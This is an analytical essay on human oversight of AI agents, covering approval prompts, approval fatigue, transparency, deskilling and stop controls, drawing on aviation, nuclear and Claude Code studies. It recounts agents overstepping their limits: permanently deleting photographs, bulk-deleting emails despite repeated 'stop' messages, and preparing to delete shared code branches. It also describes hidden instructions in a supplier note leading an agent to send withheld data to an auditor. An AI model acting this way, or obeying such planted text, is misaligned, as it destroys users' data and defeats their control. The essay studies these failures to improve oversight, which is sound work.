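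In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a demanding control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked through simulations in which the human, the computer or both performed each function, and the automation failed several times.

Automating the last function, carrying out the choice, improved performance most while the system worked. But when the system failed, people recovered less well if it had been performing that function for them. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

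Automation can free people to pay attention to the situation, so it doesn't always reduce awareness. The effect depends on which part of the job they give up. An agent usually generates, selects and executes its own steps, leaving the user to monitor. An approval prompt gives the user back a little of the selection but none of the execution. Asking people to agree also doesn't ensure that they work the decision out for themselves. Pilots asked to consent to a machine's proposals have missed conflicts in them.

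### Students in laboratories and crews in control rooms

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but leads to lower situation awareness and worse performance when it fails.

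On a scale from −1 to 1, the degree of automation had moderate correlations of 0.51 with routine performance, −0.34 with performance after people had to resume the task by hand, and −0.29 with situation awareness. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The trade-off was considerably steeper in the six experiments comparing machines that only supplied or analysed information with machines that also helped choose the action. Agents belong in the second group. But the participants in most of the 18 experiments were students, and few of the tasks resembled a real job.

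Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect, which predicts that situation awareness falls as automation increases. Licensed nuclear operating crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale plant simulator, with varying amounts of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning did not observe the predicted effects on workload or on performance during failures. In a reply to a critic, they also argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should be wary of predicting performance in one from experiments on the other.

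Wickens and colleagues object to several features of the experiment. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. A valve in the plant failed, but the procedure system kept working, so more help from it would naturally make the fault easier to deal with. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which plant parameters were important, not what their values were, and someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

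For someone overseeing an agent, the point about the valve matters most. In the storage case, the agent made the mistake, and nothing was wrong with the account. The lumberjack effect concerns this kind of situation, but Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not create it. Still, their result is a good reason not to apply findings about students directly to trained professionals. A systems administrator with years of experience may stay aware under a degree of automation that would leave the owner of a surveying firm unable to follow what the agent was doing.

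### Showing people the machine's plans, reasons and predictions

If people lose awareness because a machine works out of sight, the obvious remedy is to show them more of its work, which researchers call transparency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three military research programmes, uses a model by Chen and colleagues that matches the information an agent shows to Endsley's levels. The agent supports perception by showing its current state and plans, comprehension by showing its reasons and constraints, and projection by showing its predictions, including its uncertainty.

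*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that used this model. College students managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong. The students completed one block of missions with only the basic plans, another with reasons added, and another with reasons, predictions and uncertainty added.

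Performance and trust rose as the agent showed more information. With the fullest display, the students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, without taking longer or reporting a greater workload. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface, the fullest display again led to the best performance, but people took longer to respond.

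These results are encouraging, but an agent that is wrong three times in eight gives people a strong reason to keep checking. Someone whose agent has been right for weeks may read even good explanations less carefully.

Another programme in the review measured awareness directly, with SAGAT-style questions about a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People were better at understanding the robot's reasoning and predicting its future state when its display included predictions as well as plans and reasons. Adding information about the robot's uncertainty did not improve awareness further.

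Extra information can do harm. In one experiment, an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy. People made better choices and were less complacent when it gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead. The benefit disappeared when the message also included the age of the report, possibly because people were unsure how to interpret an hour-old fog warning. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, explanations seemed to hurt the performance of those prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

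van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. They found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised an agent. They did not extend this conclusion to experiments in which people only monitored. van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, adds an experiment with 34 ship navigators supervising an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload.

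*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear operators. Transparency appeared to help in the two that dealt with local automation, such as controllers and interlocks. The benefits did not appear in the third, in which an automated system took control and carried out whole procedures while separate agent displays showed its activity. Of the three experiments, the third most resembles the use of an AI agent, which is a reason for caution about expecting transparency to help there.

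Letting overseers choose how much they see may not help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose the level was no better than fixing it for them.

Today's agents pose a further problem because a language model writes its own explanations, whereas Mercado and colleagues used a simulated agent and controlled what it displayed. The storage agent's explanation would only have repeated its mistake. Seeing a photograph from each folder side by side would have let the owner check.

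### Does using agents wear away the skills that oversight needs?

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that using AI over months or years weakens people's attention, critical judgement and knowledge of their own field, all of which they need to oversee agents.

Some of the cited studies show people taking shortcuts. Experienced developers supervising coding agents, for example, assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This doesn't show whether they had become less able to check the code properly, since they may have decided that a full check was not worth the time.

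Other studies measure something closer to mental effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite, as initial evidence, a finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay is different from overseeing an agent, and lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't necessarily mean a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers who find supervising agents stultifying, which is good evidence that the work is boring but weaker evidence that it reduces ability.

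Medical research has come closer to measuring a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI software that points out possible growths, and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after.

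The drop is worrying, but this was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients, the season or other trends could explain some of it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a 2026 report on a prospective trial, also calls the evidence on deskilling scarce.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the Polish study shows only that doctors got worse at finding growths without help, not that they got worse at catching the software's mistakes. Bainbridge's argument links the two skills, because someone who can no longer do a job well is badly placed to judge how a machine does it. That inference is plausible but needs its own test, ideally a study that spends months following people who oversee agents and counts the errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues call for more empirical research on cognitive decline in different settings.

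Their slogan also combines two problems that call for different remedies. A developer who hands over all programming to an agent loses practice and needs to write some code. Spending six hours approving an agent's actions makes a developer tired, and rest may restore their attention. Much of the evidence for lasting decline concerns using AI to do the work rather than supervising it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop. If companies treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train models on it, tired overseers will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Later models will then produce more of them, making careful review even less likely. Some evidence supports parts of this, such as findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but the complete loop is a hypothesis. It also depends on developers' choices, because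 a company could check approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right before using them for training.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people documents to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan with many steps is under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. They argue more convincingly that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong or inspire too much trust, and no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. The transparency experiments fit this argument fairly well. Good displays often helped, but unevenly, and the experiments don't show that people keep their skills over years.

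To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested giving them manual control for a short period in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do their underlying work regularly without AI, and also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge had earlier warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling overseers in advance that some errors are planted, and revealing each one afterwards, might avoid this. The owner of the surveying firm could stay in practice by filing one job's photographs by hand now and then, which would be enough to remember how the camera numbers them.

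## Approving actions before they happen

An approval prompt is the purest form of veto, because a person can block the action by doing nothing. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined used approval prompts.

It is less clear how much awareness the prompt provides. A person may know exactly what a command will do and still not notice that it breaks an instruction they gave an hour earlier.

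### Pilots who agreed to the wrong action

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot approves. The reason they gave most often was control. They leaned more towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short, their workload was high or the task was not critical.

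*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether requiring pilots' consent gives them control over the automation. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilot was supposed to notice it and refuse or correct what the automation proposed.

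The conflicts were of the two kinds that *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had defined. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break another restriction on the flight, or tell the crew to descend to an altitude above the one they are at. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly, doing less or more than the pilot expects, or doing the task in an unexpected way.

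Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that when a 757 pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight management computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply, and the pilot may not discover until too late that they are gone.

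Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation, combined with pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. According to Olson, the two interact because pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check the readings that should change if the system is doing what they expect. This works well for noticing that an expected action is missing, but an extra action shows up somewhere the pilot has no reason to look. Even among pilots in one simulator study who opened the computer page with the necessary information, nearly 25% missed the error because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

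Olson also describes an experiment in which the automation loaded clearances into the flight computer for the pilots. The pilots became less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their own, apparently because they had lost track of how high they were. An approval prompt is similar, since the agent has already written the command and the user only has to agree.

These professional pilots had trouble knowing what they were agreeing to. Boredom and a long run of harmless requests are unlikely to explain this, because the pilots met a conflict on every descent, far more often than they would on real flights.

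Agents also do more than people expect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", outdated parallel versions of a program's code. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Someone expecting a clean-up could easily approve a command that deletes branches.

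### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that people using Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so even a perfectly attentive overseer would approve nearly everything. The 97% figure therefore does not prove that people have stopped reading. To distinguish attentive overseers from inattentive ones, someone has to insert a command that they ought to refuse.

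Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 89%. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

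| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Using both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

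These rates are so low that the prompts may not be worth using. In the earlier example of 100 deletions, allowing everything cost $400. If an overseer catches 13.6% of the harmful deletions and refuses 3% of the harmless ones (roughly the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general), the average loss falls only to $375. If the overseer catches only 5% of the harmful ones, the loss rises to $409, so the prompts do slightly more harm than good even before counting the time spent answering them. If accidents were more expensive, the prompts would reduce the average loss again, but most of those accidents would still happen.

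The testers' results may not apply directly to everyday work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people who could lose a week of their own code may read more carefully. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people as they grew tired. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared may have clicked faster from the start.

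Anthropic also makes the automated check, so it has an interest in the comparison. This kind of check is better suited to clearly dangerous commands than to ambiguous ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

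Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

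### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, just under half said they read the requests carefully, and about a third said they skim them. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

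People cope by checking some requests more closely than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but the pilots' experience suggests a weakness, because a request can look exactly as expected and still do something extra.

Many developers who review their agents' code carefully still often approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code does not make up for this, because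 a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Some other difference between the groups may explain it, since it seems unlikely that learning about accidents made people careless. But the result gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will fix the problem.

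There is also some evidence that people's approval behavior changes over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people as they reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects, a slower and more deliberate kind of approval than answering a prompt. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on individual lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of changes written by people declined over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

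Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. However, they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved. Better code would deserve more approvals and give reviewers less to comment on.

The term "approval fatigue" can be misleading because it suggests that people need rest. If they have learned from hundreds of harmless requests to expect the next one to be harmless too, rest won't change that expectation, which will usually be right. In that case they need fewer prompts, so that each one is more likely to deserve a careful look.

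Too many prompts can also lead overseers to switch them off and lose their veto. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and identified user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to go ahead without asking.

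### Requests that people read but cannot judge

In 31 of the file-damage reports, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Some commands were long and hard to interpret, but short ones could be just as opaque. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in `setup.py`.

Plain language removes this obstacle, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that it is not enough. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people was given a plain description of each action and had to allow or refuse it.

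This group approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for a call. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages. Answering all 18 prompts took under two and a half minutes on average, so fatigue can't have contributed much to these approvals.

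Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Some people may have thought the call to the airport was a good idea, and nothing real was at stake. But a third of the group approved a permanent deletion they had never asked for, even though the prompt described it plainly.

Another group first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. People in every group reported feeling highly in control. Like the airline pilots, they valued being asked, but that is little evidence of how well they used the opportunity.

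### Violations spread over several steps

Some requests look harmless even to a careful reader who understands them, because the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user said to withhold.

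Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a person can recognise only by relating the request to earlier events. In a local violation, the problem is visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. A cumulative violation can happen without an attacker. For example, whether deleting the surveying firm's photographs was acceptable or disastrous depended on how the agent had decided, earlier that night, which files were duplicates.

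The proposed remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that shows the reviewer the relevant history. Behind it, a program records what the agent does without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent writes a file, the program records every source the agent used and everything those sources came from. The record for `report.csv` therefore includes the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls the file.

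The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined effect, which is that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and the agent now proposes to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement, but must judge for themselves whether the action breaks the restriction.

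Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people using each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six harmless and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
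| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The third version added both the user's instruction and the history, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reminding people what they had asked for may explain much of the improvement.

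Organising the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but this is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the ledger and the log did equally well, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain how a file passed through several intermediate versions.

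Reviewers with more information also refused more harmless requests. General caution could therefore explain some of the drop in approvals of unsafe requests, though that drop was far larger than the one for harmless requests.

Two conditions of the experiment would rarely hold in practice. Half the requests were unsafe, whereas an agent's user may see hundreds of harmless requests for every bad one. The statements of consequence were also correct, but in a separate test without people, the program that produces them flagged 89% of violations, and it missed more when its records were incomplete. A reviewer who came to rely on the statements might be less likely to catch the violations the program misses.

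A reviewer also can't tell from ancestry alone whether a file contains copied rows or only totals, because both come from the raw rows. To find out, the reviewer needs to be able to open the underlying events and see whether the agent copied the rows or summed them.

### What a prompt must show

An overseer can give informed consent only if the approval prompt lets them compare what will happen with what they wanted. The prompt must quote their original instruction, since they may not keep it in mind while working through requests. It must also describe the action's effect instead of the command that produces it, and state whether anyone can undo it.

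Based on the pilots' results, the prompt should also point out anything the action does beyond what the person asked for, because that is where they are least likely to look. As in the invoice example, it should include the relevant history, taken from a record that the agent did not write, and show any gaps in that record.

If the surveying firm's owner had been awake at 1 a.m., the agent might have sent a typical prompt requesting permission to delete a duplicate folder. A better prompt would have stated that the agent was about to permanently delete 212 photographs, that the owner had asked only for a lower bill, and that the agent had matched the files by name without comparing their contents. Anyone who knew how the firm's camera numbers its files would then have had a reason to refuse.

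An approval request should also make clear what the answer covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the owner had only refused to let the agent delete that folder, the agent could have gone on to the next pair with matching names. The owner needed a way to tell it to stop treating matching names as proof. Approval is ambiguous in the same way, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may only be tired.

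At the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision, the owner would have needed about three hours and 40 minutes to answer a prompt like this for each of the agent's 400 tool calls. Few people would do that, and those who tried would probably start skimming long before the end. An agent can therefore use informative prompts only if it asks about a small share of its actions.

### Why people question plans more than single actions

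A plan comes closer to meeting these requirements than most action prompts. It describes the work in terms of the user's goal, so the user can compare it with what they wanted without decoding a command. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach, or changed more than they asked for. A user can spot all three in a plan. Only about a third said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command, the kind of problem an action prompt is supposed to reveal.

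Plans also need approval less often than individual actions do, so people have less chance to get used to approving them. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out.

People reject 39% of plans and only 3% of actions, partly because rejecting a plan is often just a way of revising it. A developer may want a different design or remember something they forgot to mention, neither of which has much to do with safety. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, most of which only read a file or run a test. The 13-fold difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't measure how much better people are at catching danger in plans. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to plant the same mistake in a plan for some people and in an action prompt for others, and count how many in each group caught it.

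A plan also helps only if it mentions the detail that matters. If the storage agent had proposed to "delete duplicate files", the owner would probably have agreed before going to bed. If it had proposed to treat files with the same name as duplicates, the owner could have rejected that method before the agent deleted anything.

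## Stopping an agent while it works

An overseer can step in while an agent is running, whether or not they approved its plan beforehand. This is management by exception, and it requires a reliable way to stop the agent.

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" on AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella thinks companies need someone with the authority to halt a model at any moment, even partway through a task. Nadella also wants the controls on what a model can access and do to be outside the model.

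According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a stop button, or something like it, that halts the system in a safe state. The Act does not clearly require the organisations that use these systems to implement the providers' oversight measures, and the high-risk rules will not apply before December 2027.

### Ways to stop an agent

A user who interrupts an agent stops its work to correct it, and the agent then continues from where it left off. Pausing holds the agent in place until someone resumes it, and shutting it down ends the run. With a timed veto, the system announces an action and carries it out after a countdown unless the overseer objects. Undoing reverses an action that has already taken effect. It is not strictly a veto, but it can sometimes serve the same purpose.

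Correcting an agent is often harder than stopping it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Some tried to correct mistakes during a run by pausing the agent and giving it better information, but two found this inefficient and unreliable. One said a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Olson cites a study of highly automated aircraft in which pilots reported similar trouble. More than 75% of the problems they reported with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control.

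Stopping can also do damage. An agent stopped while moving a firm's records to a new system may leave half of them in the old one. Olson describes a Boeing 747 that lost an engine while cruising off San Francisco. As it slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the crew could not easily see how much. When they switched the autopilot off, the controls surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they regained control. An overseer similarly needs to know what an agent is doing before switching it off.

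### The argument for watching instead of approving

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that an overseer does not have to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It advises against rules that require approval of every action, because these would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

A stronger claim is that watching an agent with the power to intervene is as good as approving its actions in advance. This depends on five premises about any harmful action:

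1. The overseer receives some sign of it in time.
2. The overseer is paying attention.
3. The overseer understands that the action is harmful.
4. The stop control works.
5. The overseer can use it before the harm occurs.

If all five premises are true, the overseer will stop every action they would have refused at an approval prompt, and the agent will complete the harmless ones without delay. An approval prompt guarantees the first and last premises because the harness shows the overseer the action and holds it until they answer. An overseer who only watches needs all five to hold without that guarantee.

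The airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* tended to prefer management by exception when a task was not critical. This makes sense because a missed error in such a task does little harm.

Their other reasons, time pressure and a high workload, are more worrying. According to Olson, people under time pressure use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy, while a heavy workload narrows their attention to a few conspicuous cues. A busy pilot is therefore less likely to notice that the automation needs stopping. However, busy pilots also miss problems when the automation asks for their consent, and the survey measured what pilots prefer, so it doesn't establish which arrangement is safer under pressure. In the same survey, 78.2% of pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point.

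### Who is watching?

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Those who did look mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards.

That is a reasonable way to supervise a two-minute task. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025, and some people now leave agents running for hours. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

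Several developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. These signs can reveal an agent that is stuck or has drifted from its task, but not one that does the wrong thing quickly.

An agent can also ask for attention. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent treats the matter as uncertain. The storage agent took matching file names as proof of a duplicate, so it did not ask. Separate alerts can catch some of the cases an agent misses, but false alarms may teach people to ignore them.

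### Do interruptions show awareness?

Anthropic's study contains the best evidence that people keep watching an agent after they stop approving its actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users replace approval with some form of active monitoring.

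Whether an interruption shows awareness depends on the reason for it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions, and the table lists the most common reasons. The last column is an interpretation.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What the user probably knew |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | The agent lacked something or had made a mistake |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | The run was taking too long, but not necessarily why |
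| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% | The agent had got far enough |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | What the next step was |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Their own goal had changed |

Only the first reason clearly involves noticing a problem with the content of the agent's work. If it accounts for the same share of experienced users' interruptions, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent needed correcting, which the study did not measure.

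The number of interruptions also depends on the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff most likely intervened less because the agent needed less help, not because they had become less aware.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Turning off approvals also lets the agent start more mistaken actions, so users have more to interrupt. The most experienced users are also unusual. The study covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

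The study shows that many people intervene without being asked, more than some critics of unattended agents would expect. To find out how aware these people are, researchers would have to plant a harmful action in their sessions and count how many stop it in time.

Anthropic's data from other companies' agents is less reassuring. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

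### Noticing a problem without understanding it

In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots tried to continue the landing. As Olson recounts, they knew something was wrong but not why the aircraft was resisting them, and they did not realise they had to disengage the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

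These pilots were alert and had every reason to act, but they did not know which control would help because they lacked an explanation.

The overseer of an agent usually has less trouble finding the right button than recognising that it is time to press it. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers use when they review an agent's work:

- They treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
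- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the output, the agent's reasons or a summary of changes, expecting any problem to stand out.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed.

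These shortcuts are often reasonable, and the researchers regard them as necessary adaptations to an overwhelming amount of material. Developers also adjusted them to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other people would depend on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

But at least three of the four would have missed the storage agent's mistake. The agent followed its plan to delete duplicates, its summary contained nothing odd, and an owner who knew little about cloud storage would have had a reason to defer to it. A second agent might have agreed, because it wouldn't have known how the firm's camera numbers its files either.

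*Regulating AI Agents* points out that an automatic kill switch requires someone to specify its triggers in advance, and that this is often impossible for agents in novel situations. This is the best reason to give a person a stop button, since a person can react to something nobody foresaw. For the same reason, the person cannot rely on a list of warning signs.

### Stop controls that do not stop the agent

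In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) reproduces her account of what followed. The agent began deleting her emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and because she could not stop it from her phone, she had to run to the computer.

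Yue noticed the problem, understood it and objected repeatedly within a few minutes. Her veto failed twice because it consisted only of text. Her instruction to wait was part of the conversation, and the agent lost it when the software condensed the conversation because it had become too long. Her later messages had no effect on the commands either. Nadella's proposal to keep controls outside the model would address this kind of failure. A harness that blocked any deletion without a recorded approval would have worked even after the model lost the instruction.

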